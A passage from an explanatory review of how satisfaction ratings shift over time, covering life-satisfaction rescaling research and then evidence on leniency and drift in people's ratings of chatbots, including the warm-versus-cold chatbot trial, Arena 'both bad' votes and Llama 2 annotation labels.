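| 1994–98 | 7.10 | 5.70 | 11.72 | 14.92 |
| 1999–2003 | 6.87 | 6.22 | 12.27 | 16.20 |
| 2004–08 | 7.11 | 6.57 | 12.68 | 17.21 |

Reported satisfaction rose by only about half a point, and the increases came when the source of the surveys changed. Corrected satisfaction nearly doubled if the ladder shifted and rose 2.6-fold if it stretched. Real income per person rose 2.7-fold over the same period.

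The corrected figures are hard to take literally because they imply that the average American in 2008 was well above the best life people could imagine in 1959. Prati and Senik regard "no rescaling" and "no adaptation" as equally extreme assumptions. They think the truth probably lies between the reported and corrected series, so they don't conclude that American happiness more than doubled.

The correction can also lower estimated satisfaction. Ukrainians rated their lives at an average of 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion. But those surveyed in 2023 rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56. On the 2018 scale, the corrected score for 2023 is 3.26 if the ladder shrank and 2.66 if it shifted. The two surveys questioned different people, and millions had fled the country in between, so some of the difference may come from a change in who was surveyed. Still,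 it is more plausible that Ukrainians had lowered their idea of the best possible life than that the war had left them as satisfied as before.

Germany shows a similar pattern during the pandemic. People in a long-running survey rated their lives 7.69 in 2020, slightly higher than in any of the three previous years. Looking back in 2022, they rated 2020 at 6.58, well below the scores they gave in hindsight to those earlier years.

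### How well the correction holds up

Prati and Senik checked whether corrected satisfaction followed life events more closely than reported satisfaction did. In German data from the 1980s, events such as marriage and losing a job explained 1.1 per cent of the variation in yearly changes in reported satisfaction. They explained 2.2 per cent of the variation in corrected changes assuming the scale had shifted, and 1.5 per cent assuming it had stretched. In a British survey of 990 people, the correction raised the share from 2.8 per cent to 10 per cent or more. The correction also changed the apparent effect of having a child. In the German data, reported satisfaction fell by 0.15 points after a birth, while corrected satisfaction rose by 0.20 under the stretching assumption and showed no clear change under the shifting assumption.

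The researchers also asked the British participants whether they were more or less satisfied with life than a year earlier. The answers correlated at 0.34 with changes in reported satisfaction and at 0.53 or 0.60 with corrected changes. In Germany, corrected changes were better than reported ones at predicting who would marry or have a child in the following year, but no better at predicting who would leave unemployment.

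These checks suggest that remembered satisfaction contains useful information, but they don't show that people rescale. If the scale only shifts, the corrected change is a person's current score minus their remembered score, with a small adjustment for memory. People give both scores in the same interview where they answer "better or worse?", so it is not surprising that the difference agrees with that answer. The results would also make sense if people had adapted and were judging last year's life by this year's standards.

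Asked directly about their standards, 42 per cent of 1,627 Americans said that their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, 20 per cent said lower and 38 per cent about the same. This suggests that reference points move, but getting used to improvement and grading it more strictly both require that, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

Prati and Senik acknowledge that the two explanations are "observationally equivalent", meaning that both predict the same reported scores, and that no study has definitively separated them. Their corrected series shows what American satisfaction would have looked like if rescaling were the whole explanation.

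### Can people remember how satisfied they were?

The correction depends heavily on memory. To measure the usual error in recall, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall how satisfied they had been. The recalled scores were 0.12 points lower on average, and they based their adjustment on this difference. They assume that the error is no larger after five years. To support this, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their income from one and two years earlier, and found that the average error was about the same for both. But people can look up or work out their past income, and two years is much less than five.

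Small errors add up because each period's correction builds on the last. Under the shifting assumption, the average gap between a period's reported score and the score people later remembered is 0.74 points. If people underrated the past by that much, the correction would disappear. Prati and Senik tried values up to 0.6 and still found a rise, but at 0.6 the final figure would be about 8.4 instead of 12.7.

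Easterlin raised a more fundamental objection. He argued that people asked about their past satisfaction recall their circumstances, such as a small flat and an old car, rather than their feelings, and judge those circumstances by their current standards. If so, adaptation would itself produce low remembered scores. The two-week test wouldn't reveal this error, because people's standards hardly change in two weeks. Researchers studying chatbots could at least avoid relying on memory by showing people a saved answer again.

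People's theories about how things change can distort their memories too. In an experiment by the psychologist Michael Ross, students took a course that did not improve their study skills. Afterwards they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, apparently because they assumed the course had helped.

In *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, Fabian (2021) looked for rescaling that faulty memory could not explain. He surveyed 278 master's students and 1,050 Australians. Each person drew a line of their life satisfaction over the past ten years, scored their current satisfaction from 1 to 10, and gave the score they would have given ten years ago. Someone who misremembers the past should make the same mistake in the drawing and in the past score. A steeply rising line with no change in the scores would therefore suggest that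 the meaning of the scores had changed.

Fabian found 82 people who drew lines that rose or fell a lot while their scores changed little or not at all. Another 98 had lines and scores that moved in opposite directions, including one person whose line rose by 4.5 points while their scores fell by 4. The two groups together made up 13.6 per cent of the sample.

That figure is a rough guide at best. More than half of these people gave contradictory answers. They may just have been careless, though Fabian thinks there were too many of them for that to be likely. The survey could also have missed people who had rescaled but gave all three answers on their current scale. Fabian says the results are consistent with rescaling but don't prove it, and that changes in people's reference points could also explain them. He concludes, more narrowly, that researchers shouldn't dismiss signs of rescaling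 as memory errors.

### A test without memories

*Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) uses a test that doesn't rely on people's memories. If the scale has stretched, losing a job should lower people's scores by fewer points than it used to, even if it hurts just as much. Harrison tested this on about 650,000 observations from Germany between 1991 and 2022, using five events: unemployment, the death of a partner, separation, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. On average, the events' effects on reported satisfaction shrank by about 35 per cent.

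The results behind the average were mixed. The effects of unemployment and moving in with a partner clearly shrank, while those of separation and bereavement showed no clear change. A stretched scale should shrink all of these effects, but Harrison suggests there may have been too little data to detect the shrinkage in every case. The estimated change in the effect of bereavement is indeed very uncertain, ranging from a 47 per cent fall to a 72 per cent rise.

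Desensitisation would produce the same pattern as a stretched scale. If losing a job once reduced satisfaction by 1 point and now reduces it by 0.65, the drop in reported scores will be 35 per cent smaller than before, even if people use the scale in the same way. Harrison thinks desensitisation is less likely than rescaling because there is no obvious reason why such different events should all affect people less, but he can't rule it out. His method assumes that an event matters as much now as it did thirty years ago, instead of relying on uncertain memories.

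### Why rankings can help

All of these methods are ways to work out what a score means. Another approach is to look at how people rank things. Suppose someone rates three conditions, including lung disease, from 0 to 100 by how good life would be with each. The person then either becomes a more generous grader or comes to see lung disease as less bad.

| Condition | Original score | More generous grading | Lung disease seems less bad |
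|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent nightmares | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Lung disease | 54 | 64 | 64 |
| Migraines | 46 | 56 | 46 |

Lung disease gets a 64 in both cases, so we can't tell from its score alone what happened. But generous grading leaves it in second place, while a real change of view moves it to first. On any scale where more satisfaction earns a higher score, R(u₁) is greater than R(u₂) exactly when u₁ is greater than u₂. People can therefore shift or stretch the scale without changing the order, provided they use the same scale for every item and their scores don't bunch up at the top or bottom.

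In *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008), Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues used this idea to study why patients often rate life with their illness more highly than healthy people do. They recruited 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated 23 conditions, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, on a scale from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). They also rated short descriptions of lung disease and diabetes. Each person then saw all 25 ranked by their own scores and could change their answers.

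Both groups of patients rated their own illness higher than other people did, and also ranked it higher. More generous grading alone would have raised their scores for everything and left their own illness ranked where other people put it. But their average score across all the conditions was no different from that of people with neither illness, and they used about the same range of the scale. They were also no more positive about the other illness. Lung patients gave diabetes an average of 65.1, compared with 63.6 from people with neither disease, a difference small enough to be chance.

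These results are good evidence that rescaling alone doesn't explain the patients' higher ratings, but weaker evidence of adaptation. Lacey and colleagues surveyed each person once, so they didn't observe anyone getting used to an illness. Patients may have liked their condition no better than on the day of diagnosis, while healthy people imagined it to be worse than it is. Diener and colleagues likewise object that similar studies may show only that other people's expectations were wrong.

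Rescaling can also change the order. The ranks came from scores, and patients may have scored their own illness by a special standard, such as how well someone with lung disease could hope to live, and everything else by an ordinary one. That would move their illness up the list without any change in how good life with it seemed. The similar scores for the other conditions rule out a general change in grading, but not a change limited to the patients' own illness.

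An unchanged ranking is harder to interpret than a changed one. The order would stay the same if people came to find every condition on the list easier to live with by the same amount, or if they had only become more generous in their ratings. Rankings can therefore show that some conditions have come to seem better or worse relative to others, but not that satisfaction with all of them has risen or fallen equally.

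## Whether people go easy on an AI they are rating

Rating inflation would push an AI's ratings up, but the main explanation for it on marketplaces doesn't obviously apply to AI. Employers there were reluctant to harm freelancers or provoke a complaint, whereas a language model has no income to lose.

Even if people go easy on AI, their ratings don't necessarily drift. Suppose users think an assistant deserves 70 out of 100 but always add 5 points out of kindness. The ratings are biased, but they stay at 75 as long as the users' satisfaction stays the same. They drift only if the kindness changes, for example from 5 points in January to 9 in June. Most of the research is about whether people are kind to machines at all, and little of it covers whether their kindness grows.

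### How rating an AI differs from rating a freelancer

People on marketplaces avoid giving low ratings when others can see the rating, when it hurts the person rated, when that person can retaliate, and when everyone knows which scores count as bad. The table compares three kinds of people who rate AI.

| Condition | Paid annotator | Chatbot user pressing a thumb | User attached to an AI companion |
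|---|---|---|---|
| Others see the rating | Only the vendor and developer | Only the developer | Usually only the developer |
| The rating hurts someone | Little reason to think so | Most users probably think not | Some users may feel that it does |
| Fear of retaliation | Not from the model, but the client can reject the work | Little reason for it | Little, but the user may fear losing the companion |
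| A known norm for a bad score | Yes, from instructions and checks | Weak | Weak |

One 3 among nine 5s lowers a freelancer's average to 4.8. One 3 among a million ratings of a chatbot, the rest 5s, would lower the average by only 0.000002, and other users wouldn't see it anyway. A thumbs-down is more like the private scores on the freelancing site, which rose only after employers learned that the site would publish an average of them.

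Most people also doubt that a chatbot can suffer. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' apologies, about 66 per cent of participants stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions, consciousness or autonomy. But ratings may inflate even when a low rating would hurt no one, as the wine ratings on Vivino suggest.

The missing norm may matter most for drift. Rating inflation can reinforce itself only if raters notice that low ratings have become rare. Chatbot users usually can't see how often other people press thumbs-down, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale has no middle score that could gradually come to seem insulting.

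### Politeness to computers

People might still be lenient out of habit. They tend to judge someone more kindly when that person asks for the feedback than when a third party does. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people do the same with computers. They had 30 people do a task on a computer and then rate its performance. One group gave their ratings on the same computer, another on an identical computer and a third on paper. The group that answered on the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings than either of the others. A second study of 30 people, using computers with voices, had the same result.

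In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people but left out the paper questionnaire. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture and then gave a 12-question test. As it marked the answers, it displayed praise for its own teaching, which made it clear what a polite person would say. People then rated it on 21 items, such as how helpful and friendly it was, using either the same computer or a different one. In the original experiment, which had ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. In the replication, it was 5.7 on both.

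The different results have at least three possible explanations, with different implications for drift. Nass and his collaborator Byron Reeves argued that people respond socially to computers automatically, however experienced they are, because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially. If so, politeness is a fairly constant bias, and the replication missed it. Heyselaar suggests that people may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. The replication could also have missed a small effect, since its result is compatible with a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

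Heyselaar favours a second explanation, that people are polite to new technology and stop once it becomes familiar. In that case, ratings of AI would fall over time rather than inflate. Third, the original result may have been a fluke. With only ten people in a group, chance can easily produce a large difference or exaggerate a small one.

The novelty explanation fits some of the other evidence badly. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, tested 25 people who had never used a handheld computer. If novelty makes people polite, they should have been especially polite, but they reported fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. How well they had done with the device seemed to matter much more than whether it was there. Heyselaar also treats a text chatbot from 2003 as familiar technology and a voice-operated navigation system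 from 2005 as new. Categories this flexible let the theory fit almost any result. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another attempt, made with robots in 2020, as failed.

People did rate a smart speaker politely in one experiment. In *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, Schneider (2022) had 100 people talk to an Amazon Echo, which then gave polite feedback, apologised for a failed interaction or blamed the user for it. They first rated the assistant aloud when the Echo asked them to, and later typed their ratings on a separate computer.

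| Feedback from the Echo | Friendliness, spoken | Friendliness, typed | Competence, spoken | Competence, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 5.35 | 4.96 | 5.32 | 4.99 |
| Apologetic | 4.86 | 4.54 | 4.88 | 5.16 |
| Blaming | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.72 | 4.69 |

People rated the Echo as friendlier when they answered it directly than when they typed their answers later, even if it had just blamed them, but their competence ratings showed no overall difference. This suggests that politeness affects ratings of how pleasant an AI is more than ratings of how well it works. But everyone spoke first and typed later, so speaking aloud or the passage of time could also explain the difference in friendliness ratings, though one might then expect competence ratings to change too. Half of the participants had never used a voice assistant. Schneider's exploratory analysis found no sign that earlier experience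 affected ratings, so this experiment doesn't support the novelty explanation either.

Researchers don't seem to have repeated this test with a language model. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts Heyselaar's result for desktop computers but predicts that people will still treat chatbots socially, because chatbots are new and give stronger social cues. Even if that is right, the effect on ratings may depend on whether the chatbot itself seems to be asking for them. A thumbs-up button is part of the app, so clicking it is somewhat like answering on a different computer. A chatbot that asks "Did that help?" during the conversation is closer to the Echo. If a developer replaced the button with such a question, ratings could rise without any change in satisfaction.

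People's manners towards chatbots are not a good guide to their ratings, since users may be more generous or stricter in their ratings than their tone suggests. In a Talker Research poll, 44 per cent of Americans said they were polite to AI, for example by saying "please" and "thank you". Of those who used manners, 68 per cent said it was "just my way". But *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, classed users' tone as blunt in 81.5 per cent of them and as polite or deferential in only 6 per cent.

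### Sympathy and attachment

Users attached to an AI have more reason to rate it leniently. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of the users it studied spoke of their AI as having an independent consciousness. About 27 per cent also acknowledged that it was a program, so many of them may not have meant it literally. Someone can know that a companion is software and still feel unkind giving it a bad rating.

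The best test would be to change people's beliefs about an AI's feelings and see whether their ratings changed, but nobody seems to have run this experiment yet. *CompanionSim* (2026) comes closest. It provides evidence that people found chatbots less likeable, and trusted their competence less, when the chatbots' messages included reminders that they were AI. The reminders may have reduced people's sympathy, but they may also have annoyed people by interrupting the conversation.

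Attachment can also make people afraid of losing a model. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer for some people and colder for others. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, and their sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It increased over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

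If that sadness had made people more lenient, ratings of the warm versions might have risen too, but people found them less engaging as the month went on. This is only weak evidence against leniency, because a general decline could hide a small rise at the end. Participants were also going to lose access however they rated the model, so they lacked the motive of users who believe that good ratings could save a model from withdrawal.

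In a survey before the trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33 per cent of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of this group had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Any leniency that attached users show could therefore affect the ratings of ordinary chatbots as well as specialised companion apps.

People could rate AI more leniently if more of them became attached to it. In *CompanionSim*, people who frequently used AI gave companion chatbots higher scores for likeability, humanlikeness and two kinds of trust. If frequent use makes people more generous, ratings could rise as use increases. But people who already like chatbots may use them more often. In that case, average ratings would rise only if those people left a larger share of the ratings, and the rise wouldn't mean that individuals had become more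 lenient.

AI systems are also becoming warmer. Kirk and colleagues had an AI judge score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as expressing emotions and showing interest in the user. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a 10-point scale. People might be more reluctant to give warmer models bad ratings. But they might also enjoy talking to these models more, in which case higher ratings would reflect real satisfaction.

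### What annotators have to gain

Paid annotators have little reason to be kind to a model, but they have reasons to give the scores they think someone expects. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, people who answer without having an opinion do so to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Annotators may have to rate even a routine greeting, which gives them almost nothing to judge. Time pressure also encourages snap judgements.

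Pay could strengthen the pull towards an expected score. Suppose a vendor gives annotators a bonus when their score matches a colleague's. An annotator who thinks an answer deserves a 3 out of 5, but expects 70 per cent of colleagues to give it a 4 and the rest a 3, is more likely to earn the bonus by giving a 4. If all the annotators privately prefer a 3 but expect a 4 from one another, they will all give a 4, and the developer may mistake their perfect agreement for a sign of reliable ratings.

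How developers process the data can have a similar effect even without a bonus. Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers often remove or give less weight to items that annotators disagree on, and train reward models to predict the majority's choice. An annotator who is right about a difficult case but in the minority may therefore have little influence.

Annotators may also rate answers according to what they guess the client wants. For example, they might prefer longer or more courteous answers because they think the client does. Hiding the models' names stops them from favouring the client's own model, but not from favouring the style they think the client likes.

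Conformity, like kindness, causes drift only if it changes. Norms on a marketplace shift gradually as many people make separate decisions, but those on an annotation project can change overnight. If a client complains that scores are too low, all the annotators may rate more generously the next day, and a complaint about leniency may lower scores just as quickly. These shifts are probably most likely in the first weeks of a contract, when annotators are still learning which work the client will accept.

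## How ratings of AI systems have moved over time

Leniency towards AI causes drift only if it grows or fades. The clearest evidence of how ratings have moved comes from studies in which the same people rate the same model repeatedly. Public voting sites cover far more people and longer periods, but their models, users and questions all change over time.

### A month with the same model

Kirk and colleagues ran their trial of warm and cold chatbots between April and June 2025. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from very cold to very warm, and randomly assigned each of their 2,028 participants one version for a month. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. After each of about 20 weekday conversations, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

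In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, at the end of the month, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. People found the two versions about equally helpful, with an average gap of 0.2 points that did not change significantly.

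The fall in the warm versions' lead is good evidence of drift, because the models stayed the same. A change in who gave the ratings is unlikely to explain the fall, because 91 per cent of the people who had at least one conversation reached the end of the study, and dropout did not differ between versions. Random errors in individual scores should largely cancel out across about 37,500 ratings of each quality.

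The pattern is what a moving reference point would produce. In Frederick and Loewenstein's formula, satisfaction is the quality of an experience minus the quality a person is used to. A warm chatbot is a pleasant surprise at first and a cold one a disappointment, but both feelings fade as people come to expect what they get. A lead of 11 points would shrink to 4 over 19 steps if people's reference points moved about 5 per cent of the remaining distance each session:

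11 × (1 − 0.05)^19 ≈ 4

This calculation only illustrates the formula. The researchers estimated straight-line trends, and 20 sessions are too few to show whether the lead would eventually disappear. Desensitisation, in which people respond less strongly to everything, would also narrow the gap between the two groups.

Stricter grading in general doesn't explain the results well, because it would have lowered ratings of the cold versions too. But people may have rescaled in a narrower way, for example by starting to judge how engaging a conversation was by the standards of their own chatbot. There is some evidence against this from participants who discussed emotional topics, who reported their mood just before and after each conversation. The warm versions improved people's moods more than the cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who had only changed what they meant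 by "engaging" would have had no reason to report a smaller lift in mood. The conversations themselves may also have become less engaging through repetition.

Ratings of helpfulness did drift for emotional conversations, relative to political ones. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss their emotional and personal wellbeing and the other half to debate British policy. At first, people rated the emotional conversations 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than the political ones, but both differences shrank by about 0.2 points a session. Helpfulness ratings for the emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points a session relative to the political ones. Averaged over the month, people rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful, which implies that the gap grew from roughly 2 points at the start to 7 at the end.

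The decline could be adaptation, or people may have come to expect more from advice about their own lives. But participants chose what to discuss from a menu of 25 topics, and many may have started with the problems that mattered most to them. If so, later conversations had less to offer, and part of the decline came from a change in what each person was discussing.

### Liking less and wanting more

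Over the same month, people grew sadder about their conversations ending, even though they felt less and less understood by the model. At the end of the study, 44 per cent chose to stay and say goodbye to it, without pay for the extra time. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the model only once. The researchers did not assign people to these two groups at random, so this comparison is less reliable than those within the trial.

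Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the model and their sadness about conversations ending rose or fell over the month.

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Liking for the model rose among 59 per cent of participants. The researchers worried most about the 23 per cent who liked it less but were sadder to stop, because this pattern resembles the early stages of a dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would fall into this group. However, some of the sadness may have been because the study was about to end.

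A developer who looked at these people's daily ratings would conclude that the chatbot was losing its appeal, but one who counted returning users might conclude that it was as popular as ever. A reward model trained on ratings from single conversations would overvalue warmth, because those ratings reflect first impressions.

### Shorter studies

Some ratings of a chatbot rose over a shorter period in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The study had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice once a day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had information from a survey about the user, and a third had neither. Ratings of competence and usefulness rose at about the same rate for all three. By the fifth day, they had risen by roughly half the standard deviation of a typical person's scores. Ratings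 of how appropriate the answers were did not change.

The version without personal information had no way to improve during the week, so its rising ratings look like drift. But people may have learned to ask better questions and so received better answers. Each day also had its own topic, and some topics may suit a chatbot better than others. About 10 per cent of participants dropped out, and the analysis covers only those who stayed.

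These results are compatible with the month-long trial, in which ratings of the cold versions also rose. People may come to like a plain assistant more as they learn what it is good for, and tire of one that relies on charm. However, the two studies measured different qualities, and neither tested this explanation.

Two smaller studies add little evidence. *Bloom* (2025) reports that users of an exercise app rated its usability and their overall experience lower at the end of the study than at the start. Usability ratings fell more among people who had an AI chat feature, but ratings also fell in the control group, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) reports no significant trend in physicians' ratings of an AI clinical assistant over five days, but only 10 physicians completed every day's diary, too few to rule out a moderate change. The average score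 for time saved fell from 4.26 on the first day to 4.10 on the second, but the number of physicians answering also fell, from 27 to 20.

People can also change a rating because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), users rated a model's answers when they received them and again after acting on them. They often revised their first ratings, especially for accuracy and relevance. Someone who lowers a cake recipe's score from 80 to 40 out of 100 after baking the cake has found out that the recipe was worse than it looked, rather than become stricter or got used to anything.

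### Telling drift from noise

People often contradict themselves without any drift. Suppose an annotator has an 85 per cent chance of choosing answer A over answer B each time. The chance that two of these choices will disagree is

2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255

This is true whether the choices are an hour or a year apart. If the annotator's chance of choosing A has fallen to 65 per cent by the second occasion, the chance of disagreement is

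0.85 × 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.65 = 0.395

Steady noise causes the same amount of disagreement however long the researcher waits. If preferences drift steadily in one direction, disagreement grows with time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for both change and noise in people's moral judgements. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, using eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Participants were not rating an AI, but the task has the same form as the pairwise comparisons that developers use to train reward models.

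When people were shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour. These figures combine repeats within a session with repeats on different days, and much of the inconsistency may therefore be noise.

To look for changes over time, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell as the time between sessions increased, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

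The drift seems to have been concentrated in certain people. The researchers classed 153 participants as unstable both in their answers to the repeated pairs and in the models fitted to their choices. For this group, a model trained on one session made more mistakes the further ahead it had to predict. This trend was clear for three of the four sessions used for training. Steady noise would cause many mistakes but would not make them more common over time. Boredom might, if it made people more careless as the study went on.

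Another 196 people gave fairly stable answers but tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer would want to learn from the first kind of change and ignore the second, but couldn't tell from the choices alone which one had happened.

Ghafouri and colleagues found more extreme contradictions in ratings of AI. They searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers, for cases where one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

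The researchers judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases, made one up on the spot in 14, was confused about the task in four, and had a real but unsettled attitude in one. This classification is partly circular because they relied on the content to make it. They took very different scores for a greeting as a sign of no opinion largely because a greeting gives people little to judge.

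These contradictions are evidence of noise rather than drift, because the researchers measured how far apart the scores were, not whether later scores tended to be higher or lower. Noise of this size can easily look like drift in a small sample. On a chart of one person's ratings, the scores of 10, 50 and 100 for "Hello" would look like a tenfold rise in satisfaction.

### Fewer votes for "both bad"

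The longest public record of people's reactions to AI comes from Arena, formerly LMArena. Visitors to the website enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one, declare a tie, or mark both as bad. Unlike a vote for one answer, which shows only that the voter preferred it to the other, a "both bad" vote shows that the voter thought neither answer was good.

*What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) tracks the share of "both bad" votes in contests between the top 25 models. The share was roughly 17 to 20 per cent before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became available. It fell to about 12 per cent after OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, and to about 9 per cent in the latest period.

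These figures measure how often voters rated both answers bad, not the share of all answers that were bad. If failures were independent, a "both bad" rate of 18 per cent would mean that about 42 per cent of answers were bad (0.42 × 0.42 is about 0.18), and a rate of 9 per cent would mean that 30 per cent were. The true shares are probably lower, because both models are likely to fail on a difficult prompt. Some voters may pick the less bad answer when they dislike both.

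Better models are the most natural explanation for the decline in the rate. The decline was large in mathematics, where reasoning helps a lot and the rate started at about 25 to 27 per cent. For software questions from people with expertise, the rate fell from 23.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The decline was smaller in creative writing, medicine, finance and law. If visitors had simply become more lenient, the rate should have fallen by similar proportions in every subject.

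But these figures don't directly measure how much models have improved. Gostev warns that users' prompts and expectations have both changed since the site's early days. Suppose people reject both answers to 15 per cent of hard prompts and 5 per cent of easy ones. If the share of hard prompts rises from 30 to 50 per cent, the overall rejection rate rises from 8 to 10 per cent, even though the models and the voters' standards are the same. Higher expectations would also raise the rate. Models have therefore improved by more than the figures suggest if prompts have become harder and people pickier, but by less if many newcomers ask easy questions.

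Changes in how prompts are classified can look like changes in what people ask. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a fall in the share of prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. Most of that fall occurred because the site had changed the AI model that sorts prompts into categories, and the new one applied this label more selectively.

### Following an unchanged model

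A better test would follow one model that never changes. If voters reject its answers more often over time, the cause can't be a change in the model. Changes in the prompts or the opposing models could still affect the votes. Better opponents would make the unchanged model lose more often, but they would also make "both bad" votes rarer, because at least one answer would more often be good. The cleanest comparison would therefore use two unchanged models and the same kinds of prompts throughout.

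LMArena has released data that would allow a rough version of this test. The dataset contains 140,000 votes from April to July 2025, with the models' names, the full conversations, prompt categories and any "both bad" verdicts. But the votes are spread across many pairs of models. If 50 models appeared equally often, there would be 1,225 pairs with about 114 votes each, of which perhaps 10 would be "both bad", too few to reveal a trend. Combining all of one model's contests would give about 5,600 votes, but the analyst would then have to adjust for its changing opponents.

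The data also covers only three months, and the site launched a new interface partway through. The new version lets people continue a conversation after voting and passes the winning answer to both of the next models. This affects the results, and Google's Gemini models, for example, did worse in later rounds than in the first. An analyst could avoid the problem by using only first-round votes, which make up about 70 per cent of the total. The main fields that LMArena lists identify sessions but not people, so it would be hard to tell whether existing users had become stricter or the site had attracted new users with higher standards.

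*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses a longer record, 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, to test whether people judged unchanged models more harshly over time. Voters didn't know which models they were judging, so a company's reputation could not sway them. The study also tracked individual raters, which helps distinguish individuals becoming stricter from a change in who was voting. It attributes the harsher verdicts to rising standards.

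This is probably the most direct evidence of drift in ratings of AI outside an experiment. It suggests that "both bad" votes fell because models improved faster than people's standards rose. But people used their own prompts, and those who learned what AI could do may have started asking for harder things. It is also unclear from the votes alone whether standards rose through adaptation or rescaling.

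### Closer calls for annotators

The way paid annotators use a scale can also change within a few months. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better or unsure". Over time, they used the weakest label much more often and the strongest much less often.

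Meta's explanation is that its models had improved. Each batch used answers from newer versions, so annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers. If a typical pair deserved scores of 40 and 65 in the first week and 80 and 85 in the last, an annotator with constant standards would find the choice easy in the first week and close in the last.

This is plausible, but several other things changed too. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. It kept adding annotators, and those who stayed became more familiar with the work. The average length of a conversation nearly doubled, from 547 to 1,008 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). Annotators may also have rescaled their ratings, becoming more reluctant to call an answer "significantly better" after seeing thousands of examples.

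The accuracy of Meta's reward model could help show whether annotators had merely become more sparing with strong labels. Its helpfulness model predicted the annotators' choice correctly in 80.7 per cent of "significantly better" cases but only 54.7 per cent of "negligibly better" ones, where guessing would get 50 per cent. If annotators had become more sparing, some of the later "slightly better" pairs would really have been clear wins, and the model should have predicted the later pairs more accurately than the early ones. Meta's published figures combine all the batches, so they can't show whether it did. Asking annotators to judge some of the first week's pairs again would be a more direct test.

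A change in labelling habits can also affect which data a developer keeps. For the models described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained only on pairs that annotators labelled "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the closer ones. If annotators become more cautious with those labels, a rule like this discards more pairs, even if the annotators still prefer the same answers.

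### Who is giving the ratings

The people who use AI have changed quickly. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports a September 2025 follow-up of people who had taken part in the PRISM study in November 2023. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent, while the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4 to 2.1 per cent. If other people changed similarly, a developer collecting ratings in 2025 would have heard from many who had not yet used a language model in 2023, and from others who had gained two years of experience.

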